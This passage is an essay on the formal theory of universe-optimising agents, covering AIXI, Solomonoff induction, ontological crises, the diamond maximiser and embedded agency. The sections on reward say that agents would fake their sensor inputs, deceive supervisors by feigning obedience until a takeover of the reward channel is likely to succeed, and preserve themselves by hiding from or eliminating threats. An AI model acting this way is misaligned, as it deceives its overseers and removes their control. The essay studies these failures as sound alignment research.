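# What an Agent That Optimises the Universe Would Need: Powerful Optimisation, Goals That Survive a Change of Ontology, and a Solution to the Cartesian Boundary Problem

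## What is a universe-optimising agent, and what would it need?

A universe-optimising agent has a goal about the state or history of the whole physical world, and acts to make the world score as high as it can by that goal. Nobody has built one. Researchers in the theory of artificial agents use the idea to work out what a complete formal description of acting in the physical world would have to contain. Three requirements recur in their work. The agent would need a method of optimisation that works in almost any world it might find itself in. It would also need a goal that keeps its meaning when the agent replaces its model of the world. Finally, its designers would need a formal account of an agent that is part of the world it acts on, since any real agent is a physical object.

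### The basic model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an agent broadly, as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Everything outside the agent is its environment. In the standard formal model, the agent sends out one action, the environment returns one percept, and the exchange repeats. In the version that goes back to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, each percept consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the agent and environment as completely separated except for two slits, one for incoming sensory information and one for outgoing motor signals. This separation is usually called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter.

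Since the agent receives only percepts, it has to form a world model, which is a hypothesis (or a weighted collection of hypotheses) about what causes those percepts and how that cause will respond to each action. A flexible agent needs such a model even if it is simply trained until it has good habits. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can generalise to goals of many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's behaviour.

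Every world model has an ontology, the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world. Two models can make the same predictions about everything the agent will observe and still have different ontologies. For example, one model of a kettle might contain water at 90 degrees, while another contains only molecules with positions and speeds and has no variable for temperature.

The goal enters as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to weighs each outcome by its probability. If h stands for a possible history of the world, P(h | a) for the probability of that history given plan a, and U(h) for its utility, then the expected utility of the plan is

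EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × U(h), summed over all histories h,

and the agent takes the plan for which this number is largest. A plan that yields 10 units of utility for certain has an expected utility of 10. One that yields 50 units with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 15, so the agent takes the gamble.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that this formula leaves theoretical problems to solve as well as engineering ones. The formula does not specify which histories are possible or how much weight each deserves, so a general method of optimisation has to supply both. It assumes that U can be applied to h, although h comes in whatever ontology the agent's latest model uses. It also treats a as an input from outside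 the world, although a physical agent and its choice are already part of h.

### What a goal can be about

Goals differ in which part of this model they refer to. The goal of a high reward signal refers only to what comes through the slit. Soares imagines an agent with this goal that receives a video stream and gets reward only when smiling faces appear on it. If the agent is capable enough, it will very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there, because its goal doesn't refer to people.

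A bounded task concerns only a small part of the outside world, as in de Blanc's example of keeping a given region of space at a given temperature. This doesn't necessarily limit what the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein point out that more resources help with nearly any goal. An agent that maximises the probability of a steady temperature, for example, could always make failure less likely by adding another backup heater.

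A universe-optimising agent has a goal about the state of the whole world, such as making it contain as much of some material as possible. Every region of space and every later moment affects how well the goal is met, and the agent is finished only when physics permits no further improvement. This kind of goal is the hardest for the theory to handle, because the agent's description of the world has to be right, or at least usable, everywhere at once.

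### The diamond maximiser

The standard example of such an agent is the diamond maximiser, an imagined agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, a reference site with many entries on AI alignment, presents the problem as writing a program. When run on a sufficiently powerful physical computer, the program should result in about as much diamond as any agent could physically create. It may use any finite amount of computing power.

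The article measures diamond by counting carbon atoms that are covalently bound to (share electrons with) exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as a carbon atom, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total spacetime interval that carbon atoms spend bound this way. For each atom, this is the time that a clock travelling with it would record. A million atoms bound for one year therefore count as much as one atom bound for a million years, so the agent has reason to preserve diamond as well as make it. Soares uses nearly the same score, the number of such atoms integrated over time.

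Maximising diamond is a useful example because it helps separate at least two kinds of difficulty in specifying a goal such as human flourishing. Human values are complicated, so any short formula leaves something out, and a strong optimiser will find an outcome that satisfies the formula but not its writer's intent. There may also be difficulties in specifying any goal about the outside world, however simple. Choosing diamond removes most of the first difficulty. If the definition is precise and has no unexpected maximum at something other than diamond, any remaining difficulty must have another source. Much difficulty does remain, since nobody knows how to write a diamond-maximising program even with unlimited computing power.

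A reader's comment under the Arbital article doubts that the diamond problem is much easier than the one people really care about. If the commenter is right, diamond is a poor stepping stone towards richer goals, but it still serves its main purpose of showing that complexity of value cannot be the whole difficulty. A more awkward problem is that the definition of diamond gets its precision from present-day physics. *Ontology identification*, another text on the same problem, describes programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They could write a precise definition in terms of atoms, but it would not settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital's definition does settle this because its writer knew about neutrons.

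The diamond maximiser as first described runs on a physical computer, which creates several further problems. An anvil could fall on the computer, and the agent would have to understand that this would stop it making diamond. The agent could rewrite its own program or build other agents to help it, and would need some assurance that the new programs still pursued diamond. Other agents might predict its choices and act on the predictions, which raises puzzles that ordinary decision theory handles badly. The agent would also have to reason about calculations too large for it to carry out, however big its computer.

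Arbital therefore defines an easier but still unsolved version, the unreflective diamond maximiser. This agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer sealed off from the rest of the universe so that nothing outside can damage it, and meets no rivals that could model it. These assumptions remove the problems of making the agent a powerful optimiser and of accounting for it as part of its world. Arbital suggests that the remaining problem is plausibly just ontology identification, which means finding what the goal refers to within a world model of unknown form.

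### The three requirements

Powerful optimisation here means a method that does well in almost any world. Soares observes that if one scores agents against a single known environment, the winner will have that environment built in and will have learned nothing. The usual remedy is to score agents across every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler programs. Breadth also matters in practice because programmers may be wrong about physics, as scientists were in earlier centuries when physics looked Newtonian. An agent meant to surpass its programmers' knowledge therefore cannot start by assuming that their physics is correct. In theory, Hutter's AIXI is a powerful optimiser in this sense for goals stated as reward, but no real computer could run it.

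A powerful agent must be able to replace the ontology in which its programmers wrote its goal because, as de Blanc notes, an agent stuck with one ontology is not very powerful. The old goal is then no longer well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. A universe-optimising agent therefore needs a rule for redefining the terms of its utility function so that the function applies to the new ontology and still picks out what the programmers meant. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding.

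The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. In defending it, Stuart Armstrong offers AIXI as a theoretical example of an agent that could have essentially arbitrary goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is more careful. It states that the thesis does not require every agent design to be equally compatible with every goal, and gives a bounded relative of AIXI as an example of a design that is not. This seems right. Agents that pursue diamond may well be possible, but AIXI is built around reward and has no place for a definition of diamond.

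The agent would also have to account for its own place in the universe. The Cartesian model treats the environment as a function that takes an action and returns a percept, and the agent can try out actions on its model of that function as often as it likes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is embedded, meaning that it is a physical part of the environment it models and changes. An embedded agent has no such function to work with. Other things can modify its parts, and those parts can work against each other. Its model of the world has to fit inside the world, and a model complete in every detail would have to include a self-model as big as the whole agent (MIRI, *Embedded World-Models*, 2018). Learning under these conditions is the problem of naturalised induction. More computing power does not obviously help, because a bigger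 computer is also a bigger part of the world that the agent has to model.

A diamond maximiser can illustrate how these requirements depend on one another. Suppose it is a superb optimiser, but its programmers have defined "diamond" by what diamonds look like through its webcam. It will take control of the webcam and feed it pictures of diamonds, and better optimisation only makes this more reliable. Now suppose the programmers fix the definition, so that the goal correctly picks out carbon atoms in the agent's model, but the agent still treats its own thinking as something that happens outside the world. Its model represents its circuit boards, which contain carbon, as ordinary matter, and doesn't connect destroying them with an end to the agent's actions. The agent therefore gives a high rating to a plan that starts by turning the boards into diamond and then continues making more. When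 it follows the plan, it destroys its own hardware and stops after making a few grams of diamond.

Attempted solutions show the same dependence. *Ontology identification* attributes the trouble with diamond to the breadth of AIXI's hypotheses, which include every program that predicts the percepts. These programs share no common format in which one could look for carbon. It suggests admitting only hypotheses written in a more transparent language, which means giving up some of the generality that made the optimiser attractive. Another option is to keep the breadth and write a utility function that covers every computable ontology in advance. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a post about AIXI and utility functions, thinks this works if the agent really does sit outside its world on a computer more powerful than anything inside it, but has doubts about the more realistic case where the environment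 is at least as complex as the agent. A solution to the goal problem can therefore depend on a false assumption about where the agent is.

### Where the requirements came from

The requirements have separate histories. Soares traces general optimisation to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on predicting arbitrary sequences and to Hutter's extension of it from prediction to action in 2000. De Blanc described the problem of ontological crises in 2011 at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and said he meant to raise the question, not settle it. For naturalised induction, Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2013 text by Bensinger.

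Soares and Fallenstein come nearest to stating the three requirements together. In their discussion of realistic world-models, they start from the work of Solomonoff and Hutter, then pose naturalised induction and ontology identification as open technical problems. They conclude that we need to understand both better to say what problem an agent pursuing human goals inside the real world faces. Soares's 2015 report covers the same material at greater length. Arbital's article on the diamond maximiser also names the two problems together, and MIRI's 2018 text lists both among the difficulties of embedded world-models. It is unclear who first grouped the requirements into exactly three, with powerful optimisation as one of them. Soares and Fallenstein treat optimisation more as a starting point than as an open problem, because Solomonoff and Hutter had already given it an exact definition and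 an ideal solution, at least for an agent outside its world.

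## How is powerful optimisation defined formally?

The standard definition is AIXI, which combines Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the theory of choice that Hutter added to it. AIXI is an agent that starts with no particular knowledge of its world, learns about it from percepts and plans to maximise its reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of MIRI, compares AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere, an unrealistic case that people must be able to picture before they can understand more complicated ones.

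### Predicting a world one can only watch

In Solomonoff's theory, an observer receives a stream of bits and, before each bit arrives, gives the probability that it will be a 1. Any computer program might be producing the stream, so the observer needs an initial weight for every program. The universal prior gives a program of n bits the weight 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. Because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, the theory measures all lengths on one fixed reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

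Soares defends the preference for short programs by counting. There are 2^N possible explanations of N bits, so a longer explanation has more rivals of its own length and should get a smaller share of the probability. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the same prior in terms of coin flips. Suppose someone feeds the reference machine random bits in place of a program. The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that the machine's output starts with x:

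ξ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

The observer learns by deleting every program that predicted the wrong bit and rescaling the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The probability it gives to the next bit being 1 is the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 next. Suppose it has seen a thousand 1s in a row. A very short program that prints only 1s remains, and so does a program that prints a thousand 1s and then a 0. The second program needs extra bits to encode the stopping point, so it has less weight, and the observer strongly expects another 1.

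Solomonoff proved in 1978 that such forecasts converge on the true probabilities whenever the stream comes from a computable probability distribution μ. The observer doesn't need to know μ. Hutter gives the bound as

Σ E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ) + a constant, summed over all steps t.

Here ξ_t is the observer's probability for the next bit, μ_t is the true probability, and E is the average over streams that μ might produce. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If that program has 1,000 bits, the squared errors over an infinite future add up to at most about 347 plus the constant, so they must shrink towards zero. This strong result is undisputed, but problems arise when the observer can also act.

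### Choosing actions

Hutter turns each program into an environment that takes in the agent's actions and returns percepts. AIXI weighs these programs by length, deletes the ones that have mispredicted, and chooses its action at step k by the rule

a_k = argmax_a max_p Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q) × V(p, q).

In this formula, q is an environment program, and the sum runs over every q that would have returned exactly the percepts seen so far, given the actions taken so far. Each q has weight 2^−ℓ(q). A policy p is a complete rule for responding to percepts, and max_p picks the best policy among those that agree with the agent's past actions and take action a now. V(p, q) is the total reward from step k up to a final step m, the horizon, if policy p runs in environment q. Then argmax_a picks the action with the largest resulting value. The formula specifies what the expected-utility formula leaves open, since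 the universal prior supplies the possible histories and their probabilities, and reward takes the place of utility. Hutter leaves out the rescaling of the weights because it would multiply every option's value by the same number.

As a toy example of the rule, suppose that only three programs remain, that the agent has one more action to take, left or right, and that a lamp will come on at some point.

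| Program | Weight | Rescaled weight | Reward for left | Reward for right | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.615 | 0.9 | 0.3 | green |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.308 | 0.1 | 0.6 | red |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.077 | 1.0 | 0.0 | red |

If the agent has to choose before the lamp comes on, the expected reward for left is 0.615 × 0.9 + 0.308 × 0.1 + 0.077 × 1.0, or about 0.66. For right it is about 0.37, so the agent goes left. If the lamp comes on first and is red, the 3-bit program is ruled out because it predicted green, and the weights of the other two become 0.8 and 0.2. Left is now worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.28 and right is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The agent therefore goes right, although the 6-bit program could still be correct, in which case left would be better.

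The real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs, and it looks many steps ahead, allowing at each step for what it will have learned by then. It has unlimited computing power, so only data is scarce. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a common method whose security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a large number. A very short program can search for the factors and decrypt the message. The program would take an absurdly long time to run, but because it is so short, AIXI needs to learn very little to find it.

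### Two ways to measure power

The sum that AIXI maximises can also serve as a score for other agents. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) derives such a score from an ordering of agents in Hutter's earlier theory. A common way to write it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν,

where π is the agent's policy, V(π, ν) is the expected total reward it collects in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is no independent evidence in its favour because the score and the agent come from the same formula. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that the measure is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn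 into a practical test.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power starts from outcomes. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it reached. The power is the number of times one has to halve the full set to get down to that fraction:

bits = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

An agent that reaches an outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, and one that reaches an outcome in the top 1 in a million has exerted about 20.

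This measure needs no reward channel, so it suits a universe-optimising agent better than the Legg-Hutter score does. For example, one could rank whole universes by how much diamond they contain and measure how far up the ranking the actual one ended. But someone has to decide what counts as one outcome, and that depends on the ontology in use. The measure also describes a single result, so an agent that acts at random will reach the top 1 in 1,024 about once in every 1,024 tries. Most importantly for the theory, it doesn't come with a design for an ideal agent, as the Legg-Hutter score does with AIXI. It only measures how strong an optimiser was, in bits, once we know its goal and the outcome.

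### What is left of the optimality claims

In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning roughly that no other program could learn or solve tasks significantly faster. He also pointed out why this would be hard to prove. For example, there could be two environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 1 leads to heaven (full reward forever) and action 0 to hell (no reward ever), and in the other the outcomes are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, however intelligent, must choose an action that is catastrophic in one of them.

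In a milder example, one correct action is hidden among many. If that action takes 20 bits to describe, an agent may have to try about a million actions to find it. The number of errors can therefore grow with 2 to the power of the complexity, whereas in prediction it grows with the complexity of the source itself. For action in general, then, complexity alone gives no useful bound on errors.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. It hardly matters for prediction, because changing machines alters the Kolmogorov complexity of anything, and hence the bound on errors, only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there can be no similar result for AIXI. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which puts nearly all its weight on one environment. That environment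 behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it.

As long as the agent obeys, this environment predicts the same percepts as the ordinary mixture, so the agent never sees evidence against it. With the construction's parameter set to 0.01, the agent keeps assigning this environment a probability of about 99 per cent. Disobeying can then earn at most about 0.01 in expected reward, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI follows it and earns an average of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it could expect from tossing a coin.

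This makes several earlier results less significant. For any reference machine, AIXI can be built on another machine so that it scores almost as low as possible on the first machine's Legg-Hutter measure. A reference machine can also be chosen so that doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy there are environments that reward exactly its choices and punish the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

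Leike and Hutter agree that the bad machines are unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine that we could use to exclude them. Markus Müller tried to find one by asking which machines other machines can easily simulate, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translation to and from some trusted machine still leaves open how to choose the trusted machine. I think AIXI would probably do well with an ordinary programming language, but no theorem guarantees it.

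AIXI's underlying fault is that it explores too little. It relies heavily on its prior at the start, and if the prior leads it to avoid a course of action, it may never gather the evidence that would correct the prior. It does learn the value of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding an exploration component such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts on it for a while. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores enough for its average shortfall from the best possible value to approach zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right standard. An agent can meet it by entering a trap where there is nothing left to improve, and BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.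 An agent that acts on the whole universe could not recover elsewhere from the damage.

### How far ahead to look

AIXI also needs a horizon, and Soares finds any fixed one arbitrary and disconcerting. He imagines a button that subtracts 1 unit of reward when pressed, adds 10 after exactly h steps, and subtracts 100 on the step after that. An AIXI that looks h steps ahead counts the 10 but not the 100, so it presses the button indefinitely, at a net loss of 91 each time, even after it has learned how the button works.

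An infinite horizon causes the opposite problem. In an example from Hutter, a worker who works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. A worker with 110 days to live should work for 10 and rest for 100. A worker who lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more, so he never takes one and his total reward is zero.

The usual compromise is to discount later rewards so that the infinite sum stays finite. Hutter favours a discount so slow that the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. But discounting would change the goal of a universe-optimising agent such as Arbital's diamond maximiser, which values every year an atom spends in diamond equally, no matter when that year occurs.

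### Computing it

No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can predict in general what a program will eventually do. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how far AIXI is from being computable, and argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable. This means that some ordinary program can give a provisional answer at any time, and its answers will get arbitrarily close to the correct one if it runs for long enough, although nobody can tell when that has happened.

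Standard AIXI with an infinite horizon fails even this test, partly because two actions may have equal values, and detecting such a tie is harder than choosing between them. The usual definition of value also assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable agent by changing the definition of value and letting the agent settle for an action within a small margin ε of the best. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that without the margin AIXI may be one level harder on the standard scale of uncomputability.

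Hutter's answer was AIXItl, a version with limits on program length (l) and computing time per step (t). It searches over policies. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before the agent starts, it searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs that fit the limits and takes the action with the highest estimate. Yudkowsky's summary instead describes AIXItl as AIXI with only those hypotheses that fit within the limits. Hutter considers a construction like that but rejects it as useless in practice, since in chess it would only be sure to beat players that search by brute force, and those are poor players.

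Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good, by the measure of justified claims, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overstates its own value. AIXItl's running time per step is of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits that is about 10^30 times t, and checking the proofs beforehand takes longer still. The measure also gives no credit to a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions with a high claim. The choice of reference machine matters here too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action. Although nobody could build a general optimiser this way, AIXItl shows that one can be computable.

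### The No Free Lunch objection

The No Free Lunch theorem seems to count against the idea of a generally powerful optimiser. It concerns algorithms that look for the highest value of an unknown function on a finite set by trying one point after another. If every possible function is equally likely, all such algorithms do equally well on average, so none beats blind search. Critics extend this to agents, arguing that a superintelligence, averaged over all goals and all worlds, does no better than a machine that acts at random, since most goals are arbitrary lists of where each atom should be.

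This doesn't follow for goals alone. The theorem assumes that the searcher doesn't know the function, but an agent that knows how its world works can check each outcome against its goal before it acts. Suppose two levers lead to two different outcomes, and the goal assigns each outcome either 0 or 1, which gives four possible goals. An agent that knows its goal and pulls the better lever scores 0, 1, 1 and 1 across them, an average of 0.75, while one that pulls at random averages 0.5.

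The objection is stronger when the world is unknown. If every sequence of bits is equally likely, an observer who has seen a thousand 1s in a row still can't predict the next bit better than chance, and no learning method does better than another. Hutter's pair of heaven and hell environments is a small example of the same problem, because both opening actions have the same expected reward when the two environments are weighted equally.

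The reply is that the universal prior gives far more weight to a world with short laws than to one without any pattern, so agents that look for patterns score higher on average. This answers the theorem, but the argument then depends on whether simple worlds really deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind it. The success of short physical laws is some evidence that simple worlds do deserve more weight, but it only supports expectations about the future for someone who already trusts simple patterns to continue. A designer has to assume that they will, and the theorem shows that learning is impossible without some assumption of this kind.

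AIXI therefore meets the requirement of powerful optimisation, but only once a designer has chosen a reference machine and a way to value the future. The formula then specifies what the agent should do in any computable world, and unlimited computation can approximate it arbitrarily closely. The definition applies to an agent that stands outside its world and optimises reward.

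## Why not define the goal as reward or observation?

A goal stated in percepts has one clear advantage over a goal about diamond. When an agent replaces its model of the world, the objects in the model may change completely, but the set of percepts the agent could receive stays the same. An agent that switches from classical to quantum physics may find no atoms in its new model, but it can still recognise a reward of 0.7. De Blanc notes that defining goals this way avoids ontological crises, and that AIXI does so. Humans and other animals also rely partly on something like reward.

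De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about the changes it will make to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also comes from a system outside the agent, which the agent may try to manipulate. He would rather put the goal directly into the utility function. The advantage of defining the goal as reward or observation is also smaller than it looks, because it assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors, and a universe-optimising agent would have good reason to build better ones.

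### Taking over the camera

Soares expects the smiling-faces agent to fool its camera with a photograph of smiling faces, because the Legg-Hutter measure scores an agent only on reward. The photograph gives full reward at every step, whereas real people frown, turn away and walk out of the frame.

A high score doesn't guarantee skill in our world, though. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about Earth. So Soares's argument applies to an agent that has had time to learn how its camera works.

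Human supervisors could watch for tampering and punish it with low reward. Soares thinks this may work for a time, but once the agent understands that humans control the reward, it will keep them happy while it looks for a way to take control of it. Suppose, for example, that for the rest of its life the agent would receive 0.6 per step if it obeyed, 1 if it took control, and 0, the lowest reward on Hutter's scale, if it tried and failed. An attempt then has a higher expected reward than permanent obedience once its chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. Until then, the agent does best to obey and look for a better plan.

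Better sensors make deception harder, but the agent will still choose the easiest way to trigger the reward. Soares compares the result to Potemkin villages, the fake settlements said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. He also cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that oscillates. The search instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio, picking up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The designers of a reward system would have to rule out every such shortcut in advance, including ones they believed impossible.

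An agent could tamper with more than the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also considers the program that turns information about the world into a reward. An agent may have an incentive to change that program's code or its output. If the program learns from human feedback, the agent could influence the feedback so that the program gives the maximum reward every time.

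*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an ambiguity remains even if the agent treats reward as evidence about what people want. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward. No observation can refute this, because every past reward fits both explanations. If the agent tests them by interfering with the signal, it will receive a high reward whatever the state of the world, and this will seem to confirm the wrong explanation. The argument depends on several assumptions about the agent, but it extends the problem to agents that have to learn their goal.

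### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this worry into a formal model. They divide the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, a device that sits between the inner environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program d for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

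o = d(oᵉ).

At first, d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace d with a program that ignores oᵉ and outputs whatever the agent likes. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in what gives them utility and when that utility counts.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Sets every reward to 1 |
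| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed test, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest sequence that passes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a stream that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids constant use |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), since no reward can exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

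P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it needs to be at most 67 per cent sure that the box exists, and if it expects 0.9, at most 91 per cent sure. The goal-seeking agent may need far less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box can produce a passing sequence in 3 steps and honest work would take 10, a probability above 1/128 that the box exists is enough.

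The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because observations it has made up can't rule out any theory of the inner environment, so it has to look outside to learn more. Ring and Orseau describe their results as arguments rather than proofs, and this one concerns an agent that already knows which environment it is in, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The example shows that a utility function computed from percepts need not lead to self-delusion, but an agent that only wants knowledge has no reason to make diamond.

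A goal about percepts can lead an agent to act on a large part of the world, even if the agent can satisfy that goal with its box. Ring and Orseau's second model, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program, suggests why. In the simplest case, the only possible change turns the agent into a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0. As long as its program stays intact, the reinforcement-learning agent can give itself a reward of 1 forever, so its best policy is exactly that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It needs to falsify only the reward, and can use the rest of its observations to watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace everything they see, so they must choose between the box and information that might keep them alive. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

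### Utility over whole histories

Reward depends only on the latest percept, but a utility function could use the agent's whole history of actions and percepts. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous function u of that history. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected u. One of their reasons is that AIXI's pursuit of reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they used.

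Continuity means roughly that a long enough initial stretch of the history determines the utility to any desired precision. Without it, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, so it can always gain by waiting one more step, like Hutter's worker who never takes a holiday. An undiscounted count of diamond over an infinite future would also violate continuity, because later years can always add as much as earlier ones.

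A utility function on histories also has to assign a value to histories in which the percepts stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stream, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction first. They weight the reward at step t by 2^−t. If the end of the stream means death and no further reward, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, while always taking the safe one is worth 1.

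Wyeth and Hutter also propose treating the missing predictions as ignorance, so that the agent assumes the worst continuation it considers possible. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so the risky policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. The agent's choice therefore depends on how its designers interpret a gap in its predictions, and they know of no strong argument that such gaps usually mean death. For a diamond maximiser, neither interpretation gives the right value, because diamond can still exist after the agent stops receiving percepts.

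This larger class of utility functions still takes only percepts and actions as inputs. Two worlds that produce the same history therefore receive the same utility, even if one is full of diamond and the other contains only a convincing simulation of it. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, notes that a function of the whole history could at least penalise actions that look like tampering, but thinks the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalties.

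Mennen's alternative is to apply utility to the program q that runs the world, together with the agent's actions. Each program in AIXI's sum then contributes

2^−ℓ(q) × U(q, actions)

in place of its weighted reward. Faking percepts no longer helps, because U doesn't look at them. Instead, U has to work out everything that happens inside an arbitrary program and decide how good it is.

A reader of Soares's report argued that one could define utility over histories and still have a goal about the world, because an agent has only its observations and must use them to at least approximate any values it acts on. The reader suggested letting V be any function that turns the history so far into an increment of reward, and scoring agents by how much V they accumulate. On this view, if the best agents under some V take over their inputs, then V is the wrong value system.

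Probability theory supports the reader's point. Let D be the amount of diamond in the world, and let V(h) be the expected value of D given the agent's complete history h. The average of V(h) over all possible histories is the expected value of D, so an agent that maximises this average also maximises the expected amount of diamond. Feeding itself pictures of diamonds wouldn't raise V, because its history would include the action that produced the pictures, so they would be no evidence of diamond.

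Soares replied by asking how anyone would find this V. It would have to combine the observations with prior beliefs and knowledge of how the agent behaves, infer the state of the outside world and calculate how much diamond it contains. He wrote that a function that does all this is most of an intelligent agent. The reader had already accepted that the proposal moves the ontological difficulty into the definition of the value system without removing it. The two therefore agree that although a function on percepts can represent a goal about the world, writing it down still requires solving the problem that percepts were supposed to avoid.

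### Computing utility from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proposed a way to build such a function. He notes that people often judge how well things are going by what they believe rather than by what they currently see. For example, he can't see his dogs as he writes, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Because he wants them to be well, he has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

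His agent first infers a model from its complete history h of actions and observations. It picks the most probable program,

q₀ = argmax_q P(h | q) × 2^−|q|,

where P(h | q) is the probability that program q gives to the history and |q| is the program's length. The model has internal states that the agent may never observe. If z is a possible history of those states, the utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u₀(h, z), summed over all z,

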